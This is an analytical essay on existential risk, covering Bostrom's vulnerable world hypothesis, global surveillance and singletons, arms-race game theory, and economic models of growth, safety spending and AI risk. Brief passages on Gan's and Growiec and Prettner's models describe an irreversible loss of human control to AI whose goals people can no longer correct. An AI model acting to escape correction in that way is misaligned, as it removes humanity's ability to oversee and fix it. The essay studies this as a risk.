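The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 shows how experts can misjudge a risk. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Physicists had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Nielsen is glad that the mistake was about lithium, since a mistake about the atmosphere could have been catastrophic.

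### What could be done

Bostrom considers four responses: restrict technology, change people's motives, police far more effectively, or govern the world more effectively.

He thinks that stopping technology altogether is unrealistic, and that doing so would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He thinks it makes more sense to slow particular lines of work. His example is using lasers to enrich uranium, where slightly cheaper nuclear energy could hardly outweigh the danger of making nuclear weapons easier to build.

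Changing motives does surprisingly little against easy destruction. Suppose 1,000 people would use a black-ball technology to kill as many others as they could. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation, so let the number be anything from 1 to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group to 500 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000. The chance of that is

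$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{3} \approx 10\%$$

If the group began with a million people, the figure would be 5%. Bostrom uses similar reasoning and reaches the same range, with risk falling by 5 or 10%. Changing motives could help much more when only a few states hold the dangerous technology. For example, the ability to strike first safely would be less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

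The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, and officers step in when software analyzing the recordings flags something suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1% of world output. Bostrom named the necklace the "freedom tag" to remind readers how a government could misuse it.

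But perfect policing at home would not stop a government from starting a war, so preventing war requires a mechanism that works between states. Bostrom thinks perfect policing might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes and conscripting soldiers.

### How two states can choose what neither wants

An arms race can leave both sides worse off even if both governments think clearly and neither wants a war. Suppose states A and B each decide whether to build a new weapon. The numbers in the table are invented. The first number in each cell is how good the result is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

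| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. So A does better by building in either case, and the same is true of B. Both build and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

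A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state still gains 1 point by building, whatever the other does. But both states will hold back if inspectors catch cheats often enough, and the punishment is heavy enough, that the expected penalty exceeds 1 point.

How strong enforcement has to be depends on the technology. If a weapon is so decisive that building it alone is worth 10 points to a state, while mutual restraint is worth 3, a state that expects its rival to hold back gains 7 points by building. The expected penalty has to exceed 7 points to deter it. An institution that could control a less decisive weapon might fail completely with this one.

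Trust can sometimes replace enforcement. Suppose that building alone is worth only 2, because the builder doesn't much want to dominate its neighbour. Each state now prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back. The two states could still race, but only out of fear, so anything that makes them less afraid of each other could end the race.

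States also deal with each other for decades, so they can punish this year's cheating next year without any higher authority. This is a good reason to doubt that cooperation always needs a world government. But the threat of later punishment doesn't deter a first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate.

A race can also lead people to accept risks that nobody would accept otherwise. Bostrom imagines the leaders of the Manhattan Project learning that a nuclear test had a 1% chance of ending life on Earth, and that settling the question would take ten more years. Bostrom thinks they would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler might not.

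### A single decision-maker at the highest level

Bostrom's general solution to such races is a singleton, an idea he proposed before the urn. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. In the arms race above, a singleton would forbid both states to build and could make them comply.

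A singleton need not be a dictatorship. It could be a democratic world republic, a moral code that everyone follows and helps to enforce, or a machine powerful enough to keep order in the background while people run their own affairs. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve other problems besides arms races. It could prevent a race to colonise space, in which the colonists would burn up the resources they were competing for, according to a model by the economist Robin Hanson. It could also stop competition from gradually selecting for ways of life that nobody values.

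He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, because people have gone from living in bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and he expects that trend to continue. This is thin evidence, since the larger unit still had rivals after every earlier step, and a singleton would have none. He also notes that cryptography might make centralised control harder.

The vulnerable world hypothesis by itself requires a narrower form of global governance than a singleton. The world would need to be able to prevent great-power wars and stop races to build weapons of mass destruction, but states could still disagree about nearly everything else. The governance also wouldn't need to be legitimate. Bostrom accepts that one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would, in theory, meet the hypothesis's requirements.

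### Great-power war as a risk factor

In *#72*, an 80,000 Hours interview about his book (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord attributes a tenth of existential risk to great-power war. He reasons that without the threat of such a war, states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts total existential risk at one in six, so great-power war accounts for about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points.

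Ord compares this with all natural risks, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, which would be very unlikely if these risks were large. He infers from this record alone that the total natural risk is below one in 2,000 per century, and he thinks the true figure can't be much above one in 10,000. If it is one in 10,000, great-power war contributes about 170 times as much risk as all natural risks combined.

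Ord's estimate of a tenth is a judgement, not a calculation, but even if it were ten times too high, great-power war would still contribute about 17 times as much existential risk as nature. He observes that people who worry about existential risk tend to treat somebody working on asteroids as a colleague and somebody trying to ease tension between China and America as an outsider, though the second person may be working on the larger problem. He guesses that climate change, as a risk factor, contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of existential risk, less than war.

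Ord's imaginary button removes the threat of war without specifying how peace comes about. Great-power war might end because two rivals come to trust each other, or because one conquers the other and rules the world. Ord's figure is the same for both cases if all the other risks stay the same, but those risks would change if the conqueror were a tyrant.

### The remedy could be the catastrophe

The main objection to a singleton is that a power strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could make itself permanent. Bostrom makes much of this argument himself. When one state among many turns bad, other states may overtake it or invade it, and its people can leave or look abroad and see that life could be better. None of this can happen if a singleton turns bad, because there are no other states. With good enough surveillance, a bad singleton might last indefinitely.

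The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument in his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He thought totalitarian regimes had ended partly because new leaders lacked their predecessors' commitment, and partly because freer countries still existed for comparison. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries to compare it with.

A surveillance system built with good intentions could still be abused later. To stop one would-be mass murderer in a million, it has to reach everyone, everywhere, and be almost impossible to evade, which would make it just as good at finding dissidents. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Those officials might respect the law for years, but the cameras would still be there when worse officials took over.

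The objection is even stronger if we care most about the long-run future. Bostrom's "devastation" includes disasters from which humanity would recover, while a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe by definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a semi-anarchic world has a 20% chance of devastation, and that humanity would never recover from one in ten such disasters. The existential risk from devastation is then 2%. A world government that prevented all devastation, but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, would more than double the existential risk, even though it would probably save many lives.

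A singleton also wouldn't protect anyone from its own mistakes. Bostrom concedes that leaders with more power to watch people might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions about a technology with a hidden flaw.

### Replies to the objection

Bostrom's most practical reply is to build in safeguards. The system could require permission from each of several independent bodies before it ran, and it could show officials only the information they needed, with names and faces removed. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to such a design, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. A safeguard that holds for only twenty years wouldn't answer the objection, which is about what happens over centuries.

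He also argues that refusing to build the system might not keep people free. If terrorists destroyed a few cities, frightened governments would build one anyway, in a hurry and with fewer scruples. A careful project begun in calmer times could prevent that. Waiting for the danger to appear would not work either, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead, while the system would take years to build. This reply is strong, but it depends on how likely the emergency is. If no black ball exists, the careful project would have created a tool for tyranny without preventing any disaster.

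Bostrom thinks the protection might be worth having even if the system did raise the risk of totalitarianism, but he offers no overall verdict. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of policing and global governance because he thinks people already know them well. He suggests starting with smaller measures, such as background checks for staff in some biological laboratories. Another is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a machine that can produce it. These measures wouldn't give anyone the means to rule the world, but they would do nothing about most black balls.

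Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the objection more seriously and asks whether surveillance could be "provably beneficial". Such a system would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people's freedoms through mathematics and strong practical safeguards rather than trust in officials. Governments have mostly designed surveillance to serve themselves, with little outside oversight, so he thinks many better designs remain untried.

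By 2026 Nielsen had some examples, such as encryption that would let a company check DNA orders for dangerous sequences without seeing what its customers were ordering. Weapons inspectors could use a similar idea, called a zero-knowledge proof, to confirm that a warhead is real without learning how it works. But he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to build a whole system this way. Even so, he rejects the usual alternative, relying on trusted authorities, which he considers a "single point of failure".

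### How vulnerable, given these institutions?

Nielsen also thinks Bostrom's question is badly put. He would ask *how* vulnerable the world is rather than whether it is vulnerable, and the answer changes as technology and institutions change. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering has made it possible for smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

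Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis is at the opposite end of the scale from Bostrom's hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen once took this for granted, and suspects that most people who work on advanced technology still do.

The answer depends on the surroundings as well as the laws of physics, though Nielsen used to think it depended on physics alone. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants have probably never seen a fire. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, but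 the argument doesn't depend on them. The same spark that would end life there is harmless in a fireplace on Earth, because the surroundings are different. Institutions are part of those surroundings, and people can change them.

Bostrom's definition already makes vulnerability depend on institutions, and he accepts that anarchy comes in degrees, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks, but it affects which remedies people look for. Leaving the semi-anarchic condition seems to be the only remedy if the world is simply either vulnerable or not. If vulnerability is a matter of degree, each treaty or inspection scheme that makes the world safer is worth something, and nobody has to decide first whether to accept a world government. But if one person could kill everyone with ordinary materials, a world that stopped 99% of attempts would still be doomed, and Bostrom's all-or-nothing reasoning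 would be right.

### The record so far

States have sometimes solved global problems without a higher authority to enforce the solution. The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom cites. But the temptation to cheat was probably modest, since DuPont stood to profit from the substitutes for CFCs. Bostrom imagines a harder case in which CFCs were useful on a far larger scale and damaged the climate only after a long delay. Efforts to limit carbon dioxide, which is closer to that case, had achieved little when he wrote.

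Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have had mixed results. Partly because of treaties, only nine states had them when Bostrom was writing, and no terrorist group is known to have ever had them. Another reason is that fissile material is hard to make, so the nuclear powers can control it fairly well. Governments have done much worse at limiting their own arsenals. The superpowers' stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Nielsen says that even after large cuts, enough warheads remain to destroy every city with more than 100,000 people.

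There has been no nuclear war, but people disagree about how much credit institutions deserve. Nielsen credits two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, with stopping a nuclear exchange. Carl Lundgren, an analyst whom Bostrom cites, put the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war below 50%. The scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think that nuclear war was always very unlikely. The absence of nuclear war can't settle this disagreement, because it was only about twice as likely on Waltz and Mueller's view as on Lundgren's, if his figure is just under 50% and theirs is close to 100%.

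Deterrence kept the peace without a singleton, which counts against the idea that peace requires one. But it worked because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, and Bostrom notes that better sensors and drones are now making such a strike easier, especially against states with small arsenals.

Treaties on biological weapons are weaker. Wiblin and colleagues reported in 2020 that the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. They also reported that an earlier treaty led Japan to start its biological weapons programme, because Japan reasoned that weapons the Western powers wanted to outlaw must be worth having.

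Near-disasters have at least led rivals to talk. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took so long during the Cuban Missile Crisis that they set up a direct link afterwards. American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks like these can make each side in the arms race described above less afraid of what the other is doing. That is enough if fear is the only thing driving the race, but talks impose no penalty on a state that expects to win.

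## Whether economic growth lowers or raises the risk

Richer societies can afford more inspectors and vaccines. Many optimists about the long-run future build on this point, expecting a society that keeps getting richer and better at solving problems to deal with dangers as they arise. They think stopping this progress would be the serious mistake. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people will always face problems but, with the right knowledge, can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow them to solve. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), relies more on the historical record. He argues that people who applied reason and science to their problems came to live longer, safer and richer lives.

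*AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes that rich countries don't need to foresee every danger because, "assuming adequate governance", they can use their money and knowledge to deal with problems as they happen. This is a good argument about floods and recessions, but it is weaker for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to respond. Adequate governance is also a large assumption to make in passing.

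Philosophers call this family of views techno-optimism. In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher defines it as the view that good does or will prevail over bad, and that technology plays a key role in this. A strong techno-optimist might think this is bound to happen, while a weak one might think only that it could, with a good deal of work and luck. Danaher concludes that the strong forms are indefensible, but that a modest form, in which the outcome depends on what people do, may be defensible.

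Danaher says any version of the argument needs four premises: one about the facts, one about values, one that evaluates the facts by those values, and one about technology's part in the result. The economic models below mainly address the last premise, and only as it applies to survival. They mostly assume that a future in which humanity survives is worth having.

### Less time in danger

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, have produced the most detailed formal argument that growth makes humanity safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model that leaves out policy. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, $\delta$, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. The chance of surviving indefinitely is

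$$P(\text{survival}) = e^{-X}, \qquad X = \int_0^\infty \delta_t \, dt$$

where $X$ is cumulative risk, the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. If $X$ is infinite, catastrophe is certain. Survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, and falls fast enough.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that humanity must pass through a stage of technology in which the hazard is 0.2% a year, and that the danger afterwards is negligible. If this stage lasts 100 years, the cumulative hazard $X$ is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years, $X$ is 0.1 and the chance is 90%. The chance is higher because humanity passes through the same dangerous technologies in half the time.

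In this model, a speed-up lowers total risk even if the hazard rises before it falls, because the most dangerous years are coming anyway and would last longer without it. People living through the speed-up would still see their yearly risk rise, and might reasonably conclude that it was a mistake.

Stopping growth is the worst choice, because the hazard would then never fall, and even Ord's constant hazard of 1% a century would eventually be fatal. Reversing growth wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

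All this assumes that everything affecting the risk speeds up together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose that technology makes the world more dangerous while safety improves with the calendar, independently of technology. Perhaps institutions take time to mature, however rich people are. In their example the hazard at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = (1+t)^k \times (1+t)^{-2}$$

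where $k$ sets how fast technology grows. With no growth ($k = 0$), cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. With $k = 0.5$ the chance drops to 14%, and from $k = 1$ upwards it is zero. So the case for growth depends on whether safety comes from growth or just from the passage of time.

### What richer people pay for safety

The policy-free model also gives no reason to expect the hazard ever to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find one in what people are willing to pay. In their main model, technology $A$ sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share $x$ of it and give up the rest for safety, by banning risky products or paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

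$$\delta = \bar\delta A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, $\beta$ measures how strongly restraint lowers it, and $\bar\delta$ is a constant. In the simulation, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard and halving $x$ cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the hazard.

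A planner chooses $x$ to get the best balance of consumption and safety. The choice depends on $\gamma$, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth $1/2^{\gamma}$ as much as before: half as much if $\gamma$ is 1, and about 35% as much if $\gamma$ is 1.5. Being alive, meanwhile, becomes more valuable. Once the planner has started paying for safety, the best choice keeps the hazard at

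$$\delta = \frac{C^{1-\gamma}}{\beta v}$$

where $C$ is consumption and $v$ is the value of civilisation's future. With $\gamma$ at 1.5 and $v$ roughly constant, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard that the planner will tolerate.

A poor society needs the consumption and has less to lose, so the planner adopts each dangerous technology as it arrives and the hazard rises. As the society grows richer, safety becomes worth the lost consumption and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have proposed the same pattern for pollution. The curve gives an economic reason to think that humanity is in a time of perils, with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to spend much on preventing it.

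In the simulation, technology grows at 2% a year and the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today. That risk rises for roughly another 25 years, to just under 0.2%, and then declines. Even under the planner's optimal policy, the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is only about 65%, partly because the planner discounts the future at 2% a year. A planner who cared equally about every generation would choose more safety.

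Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that a sudden leap of ten years' worth of technology would raise the chance of survival from 65% to about 65.7%, because it would skip the risk of those ten years. A lasting doubling of the speed of technological progress, at every level of technology, would matter more. It would at least halve cumulative risk and raise the chance of survival to about 81% or more.

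Most of the risk in the simulation comes after the peak, because the hazard then declines so slowly. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. The next 25 years account for less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative risk. The 65% figure therefore depends on good policy continuing for many centuries after the peak.

### What has to be true for humanity to survive

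With such a planner, the model allows a positive chance of long-term survival only under certain conditions.

- **Safety has to scale.** $\beta$ must exceed $\alpha$, so that a society can lower the hazard without consuming less than before. Otherwise people could keep the danger down only by becoming poorer and poorer. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a first draft written alone, conceded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish fast.
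- **The value of extra consumption has to fall fast enough.** $\gamma$ must be greater than 1. If it is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to $1/t$, which is too slow: the second thousand years, the next two thousand and the four thousand after that each add about the same risk. If it is less than 1, the hazard settles at a fixed level above zero.
- **Growth has to continue, and fast enough.** With the simulation's values, survival would be impossible if technology improved by the same absolute amount each year, rather than the same percentage.

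Of these conditions, the one that matters most for humanity's survival has the least evidence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take $\gamma$ = 1.5 from the macroeconomic literature, where estimates between 1 and 2 are standard, but those estimates come from societies much poorer than the ones in the later part of the curve. They have no comparable measurements of $\alpha$ or $\beta$, and chose those values partly to make the graph clear.

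The philosopher David Thorstad objected that an earlier version of the model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology. The forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains that if consumption isn't the source, the model gives no strong reason to expect the risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this problem because technology now raises the hazard directly. But people in the newer model can still reduce any danger by giving up consumption, so the doubt is now about whether $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha$.

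### The missing planner

In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft pointed out that nobody is in the planner's position. Governments buy dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they can still fear this however rich they become. In the arms race between two states described earlier, making both richer would not stop them building the weapon unless it also changed what they gain by building it.

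Competition between companies can have the same effect. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It finds that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical questions.

Some evidence suggests that richer societies give safety more weight. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), economic models with this feature seem consistent with the data. The evidence is less clear for existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing it in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think the true figure is much higher if it includes the products and profits that people forgo because of regulation.

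Low spending on safety doesn't refute the model, because its planner spends nothing until the hazard peaks. But this also makes the model hard to test today, as a wise planner and a negligent one would behave in much the same way. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whom Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, argue that actual policy falls far short of what is justified even for someone who discounts the future at an ordinary rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could overturn their result. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth makes people safer in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

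### Risk per year and risk per technology

The danger discussed so far comes from living with a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Danger could also come from introducing a technology, which they call transition risk. For example, a laboratory might not survive switching on a new kind of machine.

The difference can reverse the conclusion. The table uses invented numbers to show the total chance of catastrophe in a world that introduces 100 new technologies over either 100 years or 50.

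| Source of the danger | Over 100 years | Over 50 years | If everyone stops now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% for each year | 18% | 10% | Certain in the end |
| 0.2% for each technology, at any speed | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 0.2% for each technology, doubling if they arrive twice as fast | 18% | 33% | 0% |

Faster growth lowers risk in the top row of the table, makes no difference in the middle row and raises risk in the bottom row. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. His comparison fits the middle row if the danger of each ball doesn't depend on how quickly people draw it. The bottom row would be right if people in a hurry tested each technology less.

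The real world probably contains both kinds of danger. Let $a$ be the cumulative risk from living with existing technologies at today's speed of progress, and $b$ the cumulative risk from introducing new ones, with the risk of each rising in proportion to speed as in the bottom row. If progress runs at $s$ times today's speed, the total is

$$X(s) = \frac{a}{s} + bs$$

which is lowest when $s = \sqrt{a/b}$. If $a$ is four times $b$, the safest speed is twice today's. If $b$ is four times $a$, the safest speed is half of today's.

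The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) bases its conclusion on this balance. It states that the growth rate that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate consumption and safety do not conflict. A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, adds that the safest rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

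The result that the safest speed of progress is positive rules out permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show whether the world is now moving too fast or too slowly. If the safest speed were half today's, it would still be positive, and the world should slow down. So 2PM's conclusion that slowing progress usually makes catastrophe more likely doesn't follow from this result.

In the 2024 version, the case for acceleration is stronger if a planner responds to danger. Without such a planner, acceleration lowers transition risk only if introducing technologies faster makes each of them less dangerous. If there is a planner and safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration can lower total transition risk even if the speed makes each technology more dangerous, because the planner takes more care. This result depends on the same safety effort protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring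 waste water for new diseases does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates this advantage, and they don't draw a general conclusion about transition risk.

### What a delay buys

A temporary delay differs from stagnation because people can use the time. Suppose a new technology carries a one-off 5% risk of catastrophe but would end a background hazard of 0.1% a year. Using it immediately is safer than never using it, because the background hazard adds up to more than 5% over 52 years. But waiting twenty years adds only about 2 percentage points of risk. Waiting would therefore be safer if safety research in those years cut the one-off risk to 2%, but riskier if it cut it only to 4%.

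*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. It considers a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Slowing development alone adds months of risk from the models already in use and doesn't change the risk of each advance. Safety research lowers both risks, and its findings continue to protect people from later, stronger models.

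In Gan's numerical scenario, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. To meet a cap on monthly risk, the laboratory has to halve the danger nearly six times, which takes at least 17 months even if it uses all its computing power for safety research. Doing much of this research early could reduce the total risk to 8%, but would sacrifice 13% of the value of five years' services to customers.

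Those figures depend on how much a month of research improves safety, which Gan says nobody has measured. The scenario takes its inputs from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If research is much less productive than the group assumes, the laboratory can't meet both the cap and a one-year limit on delay. The 8% is best read as an illustration of how much a delay could achieve if safety research works.

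### How much risk is growth worth?

Even if growth raises the risk, people might accept some danger in return for much better lives. The economist Charles Jones examines how much in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where a planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simple version, as Markus Academy (2023) summarises it, the planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption.

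The Digital Speaker's *AI* reports Jones's best-known example, in which AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. People might use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in exchange for incomes about 50 times as high.

A short calculation shows where that answer comes from. Assume that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption; an estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite for the United States in 2019 is about five. The planner then chooses the number of years $T$ that maximises

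$$e^{-0.01T} \times u\!\left(e^{0.1T}\right), \qquad u(c) = 6 + \frac{1 - c^{1-\gamma}}{\gamma - 1}$$

where $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's, and $u(c) = 6 + \ln c$ when $\gamma$ is 1. The last column of the table answers a different question: what is the largest one-off risk worth taking for *unlimited* income?

| $\gamma$ | Years of use | Final income, as a multiple of today's | Total risk accepted | Largest one-off risk for unlimited income |
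|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | Anything below 100% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 2.3 | 8% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% | 8% |

When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, so utility can rise without limit. When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite income only raises utility from 6 to 7. A gain of 1 out of a possible 7 justifies at most a one-in-seven risk. Whether the planner accepts the one-in-three gamble therefore depends on $\gamma$, and a modest increase in $\gamma$ makes the planner eight times as cautious.

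According to Faster, Please!, Jones allows an important exception: people might accept more risk if AI could also lengthen their lives. Extra years don't lose their value the way extra dollars do. A technology that doubled everyone's remaining years at today's quality of life would be worth a one-off extinction risk of up to 50%, whatever the value of $\gamma$. But this calculation counts only people already alive. If we also count the generations that extinction would prevent, a few extra decades for the present one can't justify anything like that risk.

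In both Jones's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, a high $\gamma$ means that rich people care much more about staying alive than about consuming more. Jones treats this as a reason to stop using a dangerous technology early, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat it as the reason that growth leads to safety. They disagree because Jones's planner is perfectly safe after stopping, and theirs isn't. Somebody who thinks that the main danger lies in the next invention therefore has more reason to favour Jones's conclusion, while somebody who thinks that it lies in weapons and pathogens that people can already make has more reason to favour Trammell and Aschenbrenner's.

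### If nobody can change course

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth after AI takes over the main decisions. They also ask how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. ("P(doom)" usually means the probability that humanity goes extinct this century, mainly because of AI.) With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal even if extinction were unlikely. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology. As in Jones's model, that preference can change if utility grows without limit, but the planner would still pay heavily for safety.

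Growiec and Prettner also raise a problem for the Kuznets curve, on which risk eventually falls because people see the danger rise and spend more on safety. They expect competition to push people into handing decisions to AI, and the handover to be irreversible. If humans noticed a problem only afterwards, they could not correct the AI's goals. Extinction might follow at once, or much later, after a danger had grown unnoticed. If people lose the power to respond before they see the danger, they cannot bring the risk down by spending more on safety.

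As a rough illustration using Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numbers, suppose that safety policy froze when the hazard was at its peak, just under 0.2% a year, and technology continued to grow at 2% a year. The hazard would then also rise by 2% a year. Humanity would have about a 57% chance of lasting another 100 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 200. If policy could still change, the chance of surviving indefinitely from the same point would be about two in three.

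In that case, faster growth would only bring the catastrophe sooner. How much this counts against the optimists depends on how likely an irreversible handover is. Growiec and Prettner infer that likelihood from competitive pressure and from how developers train AI, but no past case exists to test this inference.

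## What decision-makers value, and how power is shared

Economists who model existential risk mostly treat survival as the goal. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think this leaves open the bigger question of what the survivors will do with everything they control. The answer depends on what people in power want and how they bargain with people who want something else. This view concerns Flourishing, which in MacAskill's two-factor model is the expected value of the future given survival.

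In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that Flourishing is low because a great future is a small target and people are unlikely to home in on it.

### How a wonderful future could fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion very happy people are alive at any time. People can live on Earth or beyond it, and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether this would be a "mostly-great" future, meaning one that achieves at least half the value of the best feasible future. They define the best feasible future as one that is as good as the best one in ten thousand of the ways things could go.

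They define these amounts of value through gambles, with extinction counting as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. Common-sense utopia is worth less than half if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than common-sense utopia for certain. Few people would want the coin toss, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They defend it by listing enormous mistakes that the people of common-sense utopia could be making without noticing:

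- There might be far too few of them. If each extra happy life adds as much value as the last, a society confined to one solar system misses nearly everything that a galaxy could hold.
- They might mistreat digital minds, which could greatly outnumber humans. Or they might give those minds the vote and lose control to them, which would be a disaster if human values are specially important.
- They might misunderstand wellbeing. Some philosophers equate it with pleasure, some with getting what one wants, and some with a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. All three groups give similar advice today, because money and health help on every theory. A civilisation that could design new kinds of mind would have to choose between the theories.
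- They might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as most countries now ban recreational drugs.

Something could be wrong in a common-sense utopia without anyone there feeling that it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims, that slavery and the subjugation of women were wrong.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of a future may be closer to the product of its features than to their average, so a few mistakes could remove most of it. As an invented example, suppose a future has ten features, each scored from 0 to 1, and it scores 1 on seven of them and 0.5 on the other three. The average is 85%, but the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A future that scores 0.9 on all ten has a product of only 35%, so it isn't mostly great either.

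One very low score reduces the product even more. An example in MacAskill's collection has scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of 0.021. A single serious problem can have a similar effect on a person's life. Someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money who suffers from severe depression may be no happier than most people, even though their life would be excellent without the depression.

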